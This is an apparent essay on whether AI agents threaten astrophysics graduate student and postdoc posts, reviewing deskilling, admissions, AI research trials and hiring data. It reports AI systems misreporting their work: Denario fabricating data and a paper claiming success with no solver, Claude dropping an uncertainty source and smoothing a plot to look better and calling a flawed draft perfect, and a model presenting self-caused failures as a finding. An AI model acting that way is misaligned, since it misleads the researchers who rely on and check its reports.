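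This is usually called deskilling, which means either losing a skill because a machine does the work or never acquiring it. Karamanis worries much more about students who never acquire it. Colleagues in Karamanis's research group use agents regularly and get solid results, but they first learned to work without them and can explain every function in their code. If the AI companies went bankrupt tomorrow, these colleagues would only be slower. Martínez-Galarza, who also learned to code and to supervise students before AI arrived, says this has put him in a "sweet spot". Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that science could disappear within 50 years if young researchers never build these skills.

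Kipping describes a real case that he heard about second-hand at a conference in Denver. A colleague's student wrote a beautiful first draft of a paper and submitted it to a journal. When the referee's report arrived, the student pasted it and the whole paper into a chatbot and asked for a new version. The new version was twice as long, with ruined figures and text that made no sense. It took the supervisor some time to get the student to admit what had happened. Kipping thinks experienced scientists avoid this because they are used to breaking problems into small pieces for students and checking each piece with a rough calculation, while newcomers often trust AI too much.

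The supervisor in Denver noticed because the new version was so bad. A stronger model might have produced a good revision, and she might never have asked how the student did it. Better models may therefore make deskilling harder to spot. But one conference story and an invented pair of students don't show how common deskilling is.

The argument itself also has a weak point. Karamanis says that nobody can separate the boring parts of research from the important parts in advance, because you may realize three years later that an afternoon of debugging taught you something. Yet Karamanis is happy for students to ask a model for a forgotten plotting command or the right format for a reference, so some separation must be possible. Bialik raised a similar doubt with Kipping. As a student she had learned to code to process brain scans, and she considers those important years of her life. But she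 wondered how much of that kind of work is really learning, and how much people should automate to free their minds for other challenges.

Karamanis also predicts that stronger models will still need expert supervisors but will be able to tackle more problems under supervision. This prediction is least reliable where a computer can check the answer. If models learn to catch the kind of mistake that Schwartz caught, the field will no longer need Alice to supervise them. Hogg would still want her to have the post, because his argument doesn't depend on her being useful.

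### Whether the training argument saves any posts

In Karamanis's story, the professor hires both students, Alice and Bob, and nobody loses a job, even though Bob learns almost nothing. The story is a good argument for working like Alice, but it isn't a direct reply to a professor who is thinking of hiring neither of them.

One could rightly reply to such a professor that the field will need supervisors later, but it doesn't need many students for that. If a professor trains ten students over a career, only one has to become a professor to keep the number of professors steady. The need to replace senior staff therefore justifies roughly one student post in ten, or a few more to allow for people who drop out or turn out to be unsuited to the job. The other posts need another justification, such as the value of astrophysics PhDs to other employers.

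A professor who replaces a student with a $300 subscription saves about $96,000 this year. The shortage of experienced people won't appear until that student would have finished a doctorate and a postdoc or two, perhaps ten years from now. It will be spread across the whole field, so each professor can reasonably hope that somebody else will do the training.

Karamanis doesn't expect universities to correct this. A department needs papers to justify its funding, and most students leave academia within a few years of finishing, so the department has little reason to care whether it is producing Alices or Bobs. If that is right, it also has little reason to prefer Alice to an agent that writes the same paper. Karamanis shows convincingly that losing students would do serious harm, but most of that harm would fall on people other than those who would have to prevent it.

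Funders could change this by paying for training directly. A fellowship for a named student can't be spent on an AI subscription, and a department that needs teaching assistants still has to find some. Students funded in these ways are much safer than students whose pay competes with everything else in a professor's grant.

Only one graduate student at the Center for Astrophysics, a physicist, accepted Sokol's offer of anonymity. The physicist said that students there talk about these questions all the time. The physicist knew about Schwartz's claim that Claude worked at about the level of a second-year student, and took this to imply that everyone in the office was obsolete until their third year. The physicist doubted that they could be replaced so easily, but was using agents too.

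### Choosing the next students

AI is also starting to influence who gets these posts. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* reports that the lead professor lets AI help screen applicants but not make the decision. He called the result the best of his career and said the process was faster, more accurate and more reliable.

He can easily tell whether it was faster. Accuracy is harder to judge, because the test of an admissions decision is how the student turns out years later, and nobody can yet have followed a group of students chosen with the help of an AI agent through to the end. He may have meant that the model's shortlist agreed with his own judgement. That would be useful, but the shortlist would also repeat any mistakes he tends to make. The essayist doesn't report what he gave the model or what he asked it to look for.

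Privacy matters here too. When someone at the meeting asked the professor whether he had read the terms of service for his AI tools, he said the advantage was so large that the loss of privacy was irrelevant. He can accept that loss for his own email, but an application contains grades and confidential letters about someone else, who may not have agreed to the loss.

Any screening also has to allow for the doubt raised at the meeting about whether fluency in coding and mathematics will still matter much in five years. A model trained on past decisions about applicants would keep choosing people for those skills.

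It may make more sense to admit students who are willing to struggle with a problem, and teach them to break it into parts and tell when an answer is wrong, than to require those abilities at admission. If Karamanis is right, people acquire them through years of doing technical work badly and then better, so few applicants will have them yet. A committee that insisted on them would probably favour undergraduates who had already spent a couple of summers in a research group, which not every university can offer.

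Written applications are becoming a poor guide to any of this. Alice and Bob are identical on paper. Natalie Hogg, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge whom Sokol quotes, says language models are forcing astrophysicists to face how badly they assess themselves and their peers. Karamanis's test of understanding is whether someone can explain to a colleague in person, from the ground up, why a term in an equation has a plus sign rather than a minus. An admissions committee could ask applicants to do something similar with work they have submitted, but it would have to meet them in person, one at a time, which would use up many of the hours that the lead professor saves by screening with AI.

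## Trials of AI on graduate-level research projects

A professor who replaces a doctoral student with an AI subscription is betting that a model can do the student's project. Since autumn 2025, researchers have tested roughly this ability in several ways, with guidance ranging from a page of instructions to two weeks of a specialist's attention. The models also improved a great deal between the first trial and the last.

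### Denario

Denario, the system that ran behind the speaker at New York University, is a team of agents that takes a dataset and writes a paper about it. Scientists at the Flatiron Institute, the University of Cambridge and the Autonomous University of Barcelona led the work. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes how a project moves through the system.

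The user writes a description of the data. An agent called the idea maker proposes five projects, and another called the idea hater criticises them. The idea maker improves two of the five and, after another round of criticism, picks one. This takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar. Another agent then searches published papers to see whether anyone has already done the project. If several searches find nothing relevant, it reports that the idea is new, so a poor search can make an old idea look new.

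Other agents write a plan of three to eight steps, write and run code for each step, and describe the results. The last agents write the paper and a referee's report on it. The user can step in at any stage or let the whole process run. For programming, the developers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, all now well out of date. In the 2025 version the plan couldn't change once the analysis had begun, so Denario couldn't rethink the remaining steps after an odd result, as a student would.

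In one example, the team gave Denario data on about 720,000 simulated galaxies, and it selected the topic of how the mass of a galaxy's stars relates to the mass of its central black hole. The first draft had some interesting trends, but the team considered its methods too simple, a judgment that required knowledge of the subject. They asked for more sophisticated methods and ran Denario again. In the second draft, exploding stars affect this relation most in small galaxies, while energy released by the black hole matters most in massive ones. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues believe this is a new result for these simulations, and that an undergraduate or graduate student would take weeks to months to produce a similar paper.

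The team was also impressed by a paper in which Denario used a data-compression method from quantum physics to estimate quantities such as how much matter the universe contains. Agents4Science 2025, a conference where AI systems were both the main authors and the reviewers, accepted the paper. The method worked well, but ordinary linear regression on a few simple properties of the data worked slightly better, so a supervisor would probably have asked a student to justify using the quantum method.

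The developers picked these examples from hundreds of complete runs on data from 12 disciplines. According to the Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario*, experts judged most of the output unsuitable, and about 10% of it raised an interesting question or finding. These results are a better guide to what a new user would get than the scores for the 13 published examples. The team's own experts rated most of those papers above 5 out of 10, their mark for a normal paper, and gave some an 8 or 9.

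Denario also fabricated data. When it couldn't read a file, it sometimes made up numbers and analysed those, so the developers now usually add an instruction not to create "dummy data". The worst case came from biology, when the developers asked it for the structures of cyclic peptides, small ring-shaped molecules made of the same units as proteins. After many failed attempts, Denario wrote a paper reporting success, with plots. The team searched its code for the solver behind these results and found none. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues saw this happen only once, but the paper itself gave readers little warning beyond a vague passage about the solver.

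Other checks went better. For one of the astrophysics papers, the team wrote its own code without looking at Denario's and got very similar results.

The speaker at New York University in September 2025 made a much bolder claim than the developers did. Sokol reports that the speaker asked why anyone should wait months for a young scientist to do a project when an AI could give the answer within an hour. Matthew Daunt, then a seventh-year student, thought the talk "very bizarre" because even the most impressive papers shown didn't look very useful scientifically.

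An hour is an underestimate at the developers' own success rate, because it would take about ten runs to get one interesting result, and someone who knows the field would have to read all ten papers to find it. If each paper took two hours to read and check, an expert would spend 20 hours to get a lead to follow up rather than a finished project. This is still far quicker than a student, but a student does much of the checking on a project, and with Denario the professor would have to do it.

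Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues call Denario a research assistant and compare it to "a good undergraduate or early graduate student". This gives the students in the audience little reassurance, because a professor deciding whether to take on a new student is choosing between Denario and someone at that level.

### A physics paper with Claude

Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz was unconvinced by systems that run hundreds of trials and label the best one interesting. He thought models might first need something like graduate school. In a March 2026 post for Anthropic, which makes Claude, he describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a single project in the last two weeks of December 2025.

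The project was in particle physics. When electrons collide with their antimatter counterparts, they produce a spray of debris, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations give nonsensical predictions at one point on the graph of this number, and the task was to fix the prediction there. The physicist who set the task chose it because it was the kind of project he gives to second-year students, with established methods and a clear end point, and because he was confident he could do it himself.

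He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude written instructions. He couldn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude worked through them quickly but not always completely. Halfway through the first stage, it wrote that it was ready for the second.

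By the third day Claude had written the 20-page draft in which Schwartz found adjusted parameters. More problems came up as he revised it. He had asked for a plot with a band showing the uncertainty from three sources. Claude left out one source because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

The most serious mistake was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, and it took him hours to confirm that this was the problem. Claude derived a correct formula, but only after Schwartz, a specialist, had identified the faulty one and told it to derive a replacement.

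Claude also couldn't identify which of the tests physicists routinely use to check such a calculation it should run. Once he named them, it did each in about five minutes, whereas a student who had never done them might need two weeks per test. He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. They found many errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms, which is the kind of shared mistake the DEV Community essayist feared.

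The work took 110 drafts as well as the 50-odd hours of oversight. Pattison (2026) reports in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, an account of a panel discussion at Harvard, that Schwartz and Claude exchanged more than 51,000 messages. Schwartz would have had to type about 17 a minute to write them all in that time, so most were probably automatic exchanges between Claude and the program running it.

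Accounts of the time saved differ. Sokol gives a year, while Pattison gives about four months for Schwartz alone and up to two years for a graduate student. Schwartz's own estimates explain the difference. He estimates that without AI he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. The "usual year" in his summary rounds the second estimate. He also says that Claude sped up his research tenfold, which is near the top of the range implied by his solo estimate, since going from three to five months down to two weeks is a gain of between six and eleven times.

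Claude saved him much more waiting time than supervision time, since weekly meetings with a student might have taken no more hours in total. With Claude, he did the supervision in two weeks and had a paper at the end.

His rating of Claude as a second-year student fits the difficulty of the problem better than the quality of the work. He points out that a student would never have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. The rating also rests on one project, of a kind that supervisors choose because it is almost certain to succeed. He expects students from the third year onwards to choose their own direction and sometimes to realise that the original question was wrong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in publishing the post, although the post lists many of Claude's faults.

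The post also says that Schwartz visited the IAS in January and that "soon after they had an emergency meeting about using LLMs". This is another sign that the meeting took place. It also suggests that "emergency" may be a fairer word for it than the reported talk implies, though by March he could have taken the word from other people's accounts.

Other physicists were soon getting useful results with less supervision. Anthropic (2026) contrasts his project with one on gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. The physicists worked out the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their results, spotted a pattern and proposed a general formula, which another version of the model proved in about 12 hours. The physicists still chose the problem and provided the starting cases, but they didn't have to guide the model through 110 drafts. They could also test the answer against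 relations that any correct formula must satisfy.

### A class of first-year students

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven first-year doctoral students at the University of Arizona used LLMs for research in a course on the structure of galaxies in autumn 2025. Most of them didn't know the field, and five planned to specialise in something else. Each student had to find an unanswered question, use an LLM to get the data or do the calculation, check the results, and write a draft paper in their own words. Most spent 5 to 10 hours with the models, which included several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

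All seven finished a draft with new results, but no draft was ready to submit to a journal. About half the students thought the models had saved them time. It's hard to say how much the models helped, because there was no comparison group working without LLMs and one semester is very short for a first paper.

The models were most useful at the beginning, when they suggested questions and summarised research that the students hadn't read. But about 20% of the time they gave wrong references, links or summaries. One student asked for a study of young stars in a nearby galaxy, and Claude supplied two links to a web page about something else. Another asked for the uncertainties in some published measurements, and the models often made up an error bar of 10% when nobody had published one. They also wrote code to download data from archives that don't exist.

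One student spent about 30 hours with the models simulating how a passing clump of dark matter would disturb a group of three stars. ChatGPT impressed the student by identifying a wrong equation in the code from a plot. But the simulation kept producing physically impossible results, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could find out why. The student traced part of the problem to the Milky Way's gravity, for which the models had combined numbers from two different papers. The impossible results made it obvious that something was wrong, whereas a plausible wrong answer might have gone into the draft.

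Zabludoff and colleagues also report that the models made simplifying assumptions without asking the students or citing anyone who had made them before. A student new to the subject had no good way to judge whether such an assumption was reasonable.

Some of these failures are out of date. The students mostly used the models as chatbots, and the models struggled to search an archive or download a table. Schwartz says the biggest improvement for him came from running Claude as an agent with access to files and the command line. An agent would soon find out that an archive doesn't exist, but it wouldn't find out that an assumption is unreasonable.

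Most of the students said they would use LLMs for research again, but only for limited tasks such as fixing small errors in code. One student, whose view resembled David Hogg's, would avoid them when thinking about the science, "otherwise what's the point of writing a paper?" In future, the course will start with a discussion of what LLMs do badly, and students will decide for themselves whether to use them.

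### Epoch AI's test of its own work

The newest models have had a harder test, though not in astrophysics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the test consisted of 11 realistic tasks for six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Much of this resembles what a doctoral student does between choosing a question and submitting a paper.

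*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models on each task against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch tested newer models the following month, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

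A model that scores 65% hasn't necessarily done 65% of the work, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. In an example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them.

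Schwartz had to catch this kind of mistake ten months earlier, and the November results suggest that models still make it. In the research tasks, Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to have models check each other's papers without a person involved.

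Routine work has improved much more. In December 2025, Schwartz was still telling Claude to move the labels on his plots. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch had partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes sense if the aim is to find out what they still can't do, but it keeps scores down and always makes models look further from doing the whole job than they are.

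Epoch also held the models to a higher standard than the other trials did, comparing them with what it expects of its own employees. Many second-year doctoral students would fall short of that standard too, so these results don't contradict Schwartz's rating. But they count against the claim that a current model can take on a whole project and produce work that nobody needs to correct.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a separate test by Epoch of research from start to finish, in which agents tried to invent a technique for training AI models that was as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Yet a month later, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical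 physics. The question in an open problem is already stated, whereas Epoch's agents had to work out which idea was worth trying. Doctoral students must learn both to solve a stated problem and to choose which ideas to pursue, but in the early years the supervisor usually supplies the question, so models are strongest at the kind of project that professors give to beginners.

### Who did the checking

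| Trial | Who checked the work | Human effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denario | Experts in each subject | Writing the instructions and reading every draft | About one output in ten of interest |
| Schwartz | A specialist who could have done the calculation himself | More than 50 hours in two weeks | A finished paper |
| Arizona class | First-year students, most of them new to the field | Usually 5 to 10 hours with the models, plus their own reading and corrections | Seven drafts, none ready to submit |
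| Epoch AI | Staff, who graded the finished work | No correction during the task | No task at employee standard |

Schwartz had more expertise than the Arizona students and more time with the models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of expertise and time. But another 40 hours probably wouldn't have helped a first-year student find the mistake in Schwartz's central formula. Schwartz nearly missed it himself, despite having worked on quantum field theory for decades.

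This is very good news for experts without students. A professor at a college with no doctoral programme has never had anyone to do a year of calculations. Such a professor could find fifty hours, which is about one day a week for six weeks, and the work should take fewer with a better model. No student loses a post as a result. Schwartz now uses LLMs in all his research and usually has four or five projects running at once, although most of the ambitious ones fail.

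A professor who could take a student but chooses not to gets the same benefit. This professor is limited by attention, because the model produces drafts much faster than one person can check them. A good third- or fourth-year student could do some of the checking, but a first-year student mostly couldn't. So although all experienced students start as new ones, the trials give a professor more reason to keep experienced students than to take new ones.

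A novice working alone is in the weakest position. The Arizona students caught errors they could look up or that made the code fail, but they needed someone else to tell them whether an assumption was sound. If that person is their supervisor, who is then already checking the model's work, the supervisor may start to question why the student is needed as an intermediary.

Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician at Harvard, thinks students should do more ambitious work. He told the panel Pattison covered that students will no longer earn PhDs for boring projects that machines can do faster, and will have to take on questions that matter. That may well suit a fourth-year student, but supervisors give second-year students safe, well-defined projects so that they can make mistakes where someone will notice, and Brenner's proposal doesn't replace that training. Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard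 astronomer on leave to work at Anthropic, was more hopeful. He argued that every answer raises several more questions, so science may need more people. He may be right about the questions, but departments would still need the money to pay more researchers.

Schwartz advises students to learn what the models do well and to consider experimental science. He expects people will be needed for a long time to reach into a cramped vacuum chamber and tighten a bolt by feel. In astrophysics, experimental work mostly means building instruments, often in jobs that depend on grants.

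## Postdocs and the academic job market

A postdoc can usually notice when an agent's result rests on an unreasonable assumption, which the first-year students in Arizona could not do. That makes a postdoc more useful than a new student to a professor who works with agents. But a postdoc's experience also removes the main argument for protecting the post. David Hogg and Karamanis defend student posts because people become scientists by practising, and a postdoc has already practised for about six years. A professor who hires a postdoc on a grant mostly wants results.

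Postdoc contracts are short, and postdocs have to apply for their next job well before the contract ends. Principe, Bostroem and colleagues (2022), in *Astronomy Jobs on the Rebound*, found that employers post most astronomy jobs between September and December, often for the following academic year. Someone who starts a two-year contract in September 2026 therefore has to apply in autumn 2027, with one year's work to show.

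Most people apply more than once. In Porter's *State of the Academic Workforce in Astronomy*, a summary of a 2024 census of American departments, 56% of newly hired astronomy faculty had held their PhD for more than five years. *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026) gives an average of five to six years between the doctorate and a faculty job in theoretical particle physics. That is two or three postdoc contracts, and for each one the applicant sends a hiring committee a list of papers.

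### What a list of papers is worth

Committees treat the list as evidence of ability because a paper used to take months of skilled work. Agents reduce some of that work much more than the rest. Suppose that coding, analysing and writing up a project takes a postdoc four months, and that checking it properly takes another month. An agent cuts the four months to two weeks, but the checking still takes a month. One postdoc always checks and another never does. With these invented figures, their lists after two years look like this:

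| | Always checks | Never checks |
|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | about 5 papers | 6 papers |
| With an agent | 16 papers | 48 papers |

Postdocs who skipped checking their work used to gain about one extra paper. With an agent, skipping the checks triples their publication list. A hiring committee that counts papers would now favour the wrong candidate heavily, rather than slightly as before.

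A committee could ask each applicant for their three best papers and read those. That would help a lot, but only if the readers can tell good work from work that merely looks good. Natalie Hogg's February 2026 post gives reason to doubt that they can, because it concludes that astrophysicists assess one another badly. Karamanis describes an essay in which Hogg explains how she went from vocal critic of language models to daily user, so her complaint is about the field rather than the models. Papers and citations were already a crude measure of a scientist, but people tolerated it while papers took a lot of work to produce.

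The surge in journal submissions probably overstates how much postdoc applicants' publication lists have grown so far. Ethan Vishniac, the journal editor, told Sokol that much of the surge in submissions from established astronomers has since levelled off. Submissions from outside the known community are still rising, but most postdoc applicants belong to that community.

The outside submissions can still hurt postdocs. In April a 20-year-old working alone in Chennai, India, wrote that his automated system had thought up, carried out and written a study of a distant radio source. By his account an AAS journal accepted it in March, then rejected it because he hadn't disclosed how he used AI. The referees had evidently found no flaw serious enough to reject it. Vishniac fears that the volume of poor work will leave journals with no choice but "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping". Editors who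 have to reject papers quickly will be tempted to go by names and institutions, which would be hard on little-known postdocs.

arXiv, the server where astrophysicists post papers before or alongside journal publication, has already started rationing. In October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, and explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions across all subjects had roughly doubled in two years. The cap protects the moderators. It does almost nothing for hiring committees, because two papers a month for two years is 48 papers, exactly what the careless postdoc in the example produces. Co-authors can also take turns to submit.

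A harsher arXiv rule may do more. According to telescoper (2026), a blog that carries news of the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, arXiv will ban authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't read what a model wrote. After that, a journal or similar venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will. For a postdoc on a two-year contract, a one-year ban could end a career. But because the evidence must be incontrovertible, the rule will catch someone who leaves a chatbot's remarks in the text but not someone who submits a tidy paper with a wrong answer.

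Young mathematicians describe the same pressures from the applicant's side. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) includes comments from an anonymous survey of doctoral students and postdocs. One respondent, who had written up a couple of proofs that AI had discovered, said of the papers, "they are good for my CV, but I am not proud of them." Another feared that employers would soon expect dozens of papers from people who didn't fully understand them. A third thought that if the criteria stay the same, the job market will become a struggle between those who can afford the best models and those who can't.

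That last worry also came up at the IAS meeting, and the survey has figures on it. Of the 181 respondents who said how they pay for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least partly with their own money. Only 20% had help from an adviser or research group, and 23% from their department or university.

If committees stop trusting publication lists, they will probably rely more on reference letters, talks and interviews, which are harder to automate. Letters count most when the committee knows the writer, so a postdoc from a small group would lose the one part of the application that committees could judge without knowing anyone involved. One of the mathematicians suggested that journals should refuse a paper unless an author supplies a video lecture explaining it. That would at least give unknown applicants a way to show that they understand their work.

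### Schwartz's forecast

According to Sokol, Matthew Schwartz thought that models might rival postdocs after another 12 months of progress. Schwartz published his experiment with Claude in March 2026, so the 12 months end in March 2027.

With three months to go, the answer depends on which part of a postdoc's job one considers. The best models already outdo most postdocs at solving clearly stated problems. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics in the autumn, and the results in mathematics were stronger still. Brandenberger and colleagues list the disproof of a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, ten further advances in August, a solution concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, and more than 700 solutions in October.

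But professors also expect a postdoc to run a project without much supervision. The postdoc has to decide what is worth doing, notice when the plan no longer makes sense, and hand over work that nobody has to redo. Epoch AI's November test is the closest thing to a measure of this, and no model met the employee standard on any task. I don't expect a professor in March 2027 to be able to give a model a two-year project and check only the finished work.

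Even if Schwartz's prediction comes true on schedule, the effect on jobs will come later. By March most of this season's advertisements will have closed. If a professor decides that spring not to replace a postdoc, the position would be missing from the autumn 2027 advertisements, which are for jobs starting in 2028.

### Rao's forecast

A. R. Rao, of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, goes much further, writing in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* that "post-doc work, as a profession, most likely will cease to exist" (Rao, 2026). Rao thinks doctoral students will most likely follow and considers this good for astrophysics.

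The argument starts from two assumptions that Rao calls extreme. The first is that astrophysicists now write papers but no longer do astrophysics, by which Rao means the creative work of understanding something new. The second is that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics. Rao supports the first with anecdotes, such as a complaint that researchers have given up on understanding quasars and settled for counting them. For the second, Rao suggests that human creativity evolved over millions of years and may be hard to reproduce digitally. Rao admits that neither case is rigorous.

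Rao also puts the assumptions in mathematical form. Each paper has a quality *q*, with a minimum of *q*₀, and the number of papers falls as quality rises, in proportion to *q* to the power −α. The larger α is, the more the papers bunch up near the minimum. Rao believes that α has grown because people now write so many quick papers. Rao also assumes that AI can write papers up to a quality *q*c, which rises over time, but that there is a higher level only people can reach.

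The share of papers beyond AI's reach is (*q*₀/*q*c) to the power α − 1. Rao doesn't put numbers into it, but if AI can manage twice the minimum quality, a quarter of papers are still beyond it when α is 3, and an eighth when α is 4. At three times the minimum quality, the shares drop to a ninth and a twenty-seventh. So a field that publishes mostly routine papers is far more exposed to the same model than one that doesn't, and small improvements in the model bring many more papers within its reach. Nobody has measured α, and there is no agreed way to measure quality, so the formula clarifies the argument but isn't evidence for it.

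There are far more postdocs than permanent jobs. Rao compares postdocs to the foot soldiers of a Chicago drug gang described in *Freakonomics*, who accepted low pay and high risk because they hoped to become leaders. The argument is that much of postdocs' work is routine, and once AI does that work, professors would have no reason to hire postdocs and nobody would have a reason to become one. People would instead learn the finer points of research in a tenure-track job, the probationary stage before tenure. The mismatch between postdocs and permanent jobs would disappear, because most of those who enter would stay.

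Students are also at risk, for slightly different reasons. Professors will see no point in spending time on novices once the number of papers no longer matters. Students will also lose a fallback, because AI is disrupting the data science work that a doctorate in astrophysics used to lead to. Rao expects people to start a doctorate only when they are reasonably assured of a job in astrophysics, and perhaps to earn it while employed as astrophysicists.

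The weakest part of the argument is the claim that fewer postdocs would lead to more secure jobs. A tenure-track post commits a university to a salary for decades, and the argument doesn't explain who would pay. American astronomy has been relying less on the tenure system. According to Porter, astronomy departments grew from the equivalent of about 700 full-time faculty in 2014 to about 800 in 2024, while the share outside the tenure system rose from 24% to 34%. If professors stopped hiring postdocs, universities would most likely just employ fewer people.

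Rao's best example is also weak evidence that AI has replaced postdocs. Nicholas White, an experienced scientist known for founding a major NASA data archive, published a single-author paper on the X-ray source Cygnus X-3 this year. Papers like this usually have students and postdocs as co-authors, who do the laborious calculations and coding. Rao takes White's paper to show that a scientist with AI can do without them, but White thanked Gemini and ChatGPT for help with editing and formatting.

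The two assumptions are also in tension. If AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics, someone who can do astrophysics has to judge whether each paper is any good, and a postdoc is the cheapest person qualified to do that. If AI can do astrophysics, postdocs lose this protection, but so do the professors whom Rao expects to flourish.

Rao expects postdocs to go before students, the reverse of the order in Kipping's account of the IAS meeting. Both could be right, Rao about people who already have posts and Kipping about new hires. Current postdocs are easier to lose because their contracts run out, whereas a department normally feels some duty to see the students it has admitted through to the degree. But when a professor is choosing whom to hire next, a new student is more likely to miss out than a new postdoc, because the student costs more in total and can check less of an agent's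 work.

Rao set no date, and the forecast is less than three months old, so December 2026 is too early to call it wrong. NASA's plan to appoint another 24 Hubble fellows is weak evidence either way, because those fellows choose their own projects and, by Rao's reasoning, theirs would be the last postdoc positions to disappear. A better test would be the number of advertisements for postdocs to work on a professor's existing project.

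### Hiring and admissions data

Those advertisements mostly appear in the AAS Job Register. Principe and colleagues compiled its yearly totals and found a sharp fall in 2020, when the pandemic began. Tenure-track jobs apparently fell the most. The total had returned to its earlier level by 2021. Nobody appears to have published totals for 2024 to 2026, the years when AI agents could have affected them.

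One low year would prove little, since advertised faculty jobs in particle physics dropped by about 26% in the 2020–21 hiring season and then recovered, according to *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics*. Porter's census of faculty is from spring 2024, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) is still collecting the 2026 data. Even the 2026 data will mostly describe people who built their publication lists before agents existed.

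Graduate admissions are a better place to look, because a department can change its intake within a year. Competition for places was already increasing, for reasons unrelated to AI agents. The *AAS Graduate Admissions Task Force* (2025) found that applications to astronomy programmes rose by 62% on average from 2018 to 2023, while the number of first-year students rose by 18%. That is about 37% more applications per first-year student. At some programmes, the number of applicants tripled.

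Mulvey and Owens (2026), in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*, report that American physics departments with doctoral programmes took in 270 (8%) fewer first-year graduate students in autumn 2025 than the year before. Apart from the pandemic, this was the largest one-year fall since 1994. International students accounted for 171 of the 270.

Much the same happened in other sciences. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics, reports a 9.9% fall in new full-time doctoral students across science, engineering and health. The total number of doctoral students still rose by 0.9%. Only about one full-time student in five is new in any year, so a cut in admissions takes several years to have its full effect, and offices can still look full in the meantime.

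*Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (Feder, 2026) reports an initial AIP analysis suggesting that physics enrolment fell by another 13–18% in autumn 2026. Together with the 2025 fall, that would make the intake 20–25% smaller than in 2024. The final fall may be smaller than estimated. In April 2025 AIP projected a fall of about 13% for that autumn, but the final figure was 8%.

However, recent graduate enrolment is one sign that AI isn't putting young physicists off research. Feder (2026), in *Smaller share of physics grads enter workforce*, reports that among Americans who finished a physics degree in 2024 or 2025, the share who went straight into the workforce fell by 9 percentage points, while graduate enrolment rose. About a third of those who continued chose another subject, often engineering. All these graduates made their choice before the IAS meeting, so the figures don't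 show how this year's graduates feel.

### Grants and visas

The 2025 decline came too early for agents to explain much of it. Departments had made most of their offers by that spring, months before Denario appeared in a talk at New York University. Agents are harder to rule out as a cause of the 2026 decline, because professors were choosing students in the same weeks that Kipping's podcast was circulating.

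Mulvey and Owens surveyed department chairs in April and May 2026. More than 60% of the 81 doctoral departments in their charts had received fewer international applications, and 55% had made fewer offers to international students. About as many departments had increased offers to American students as had reduced them. One would expect this pattern from visa trouble, since professors who thought Claude could do a student's work would have no reason to cut only international offers.

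The chairs' comments fit the same explanation. One said that international applications had dropped by over 30% and the department was making fewer offers because research budgets were tight. Another faced a 10% cut in the teaching budget and expected to shrink the graduate programme to match. The seven dominant themes that Mulvey and Owens list include visas, funding and enrolment limits, but not AI.

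I put some weight on that silence, but not too much. The survey was about enrolment and visa policy, which would have steered the comments toward those topics. A chair also sees only how many students each professor offers to support. If a professor spends less on students because an agent now does some of the work, the chair may record only a shortage of grant money.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that by early September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had awarded half as many astronomy grants as it did on average in 2021–2024. Physics grants were down by only about 13%. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) explain in *Before the Exodus?* that part of the general decline in grants comes from a new rule requiring agencies to pay out multi-year grants in one lump sum, which leaves less money for new ones. Professors who win a grant can still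 pay a postdoc for the full term, but those who don't will have no money to hire one in 2027.

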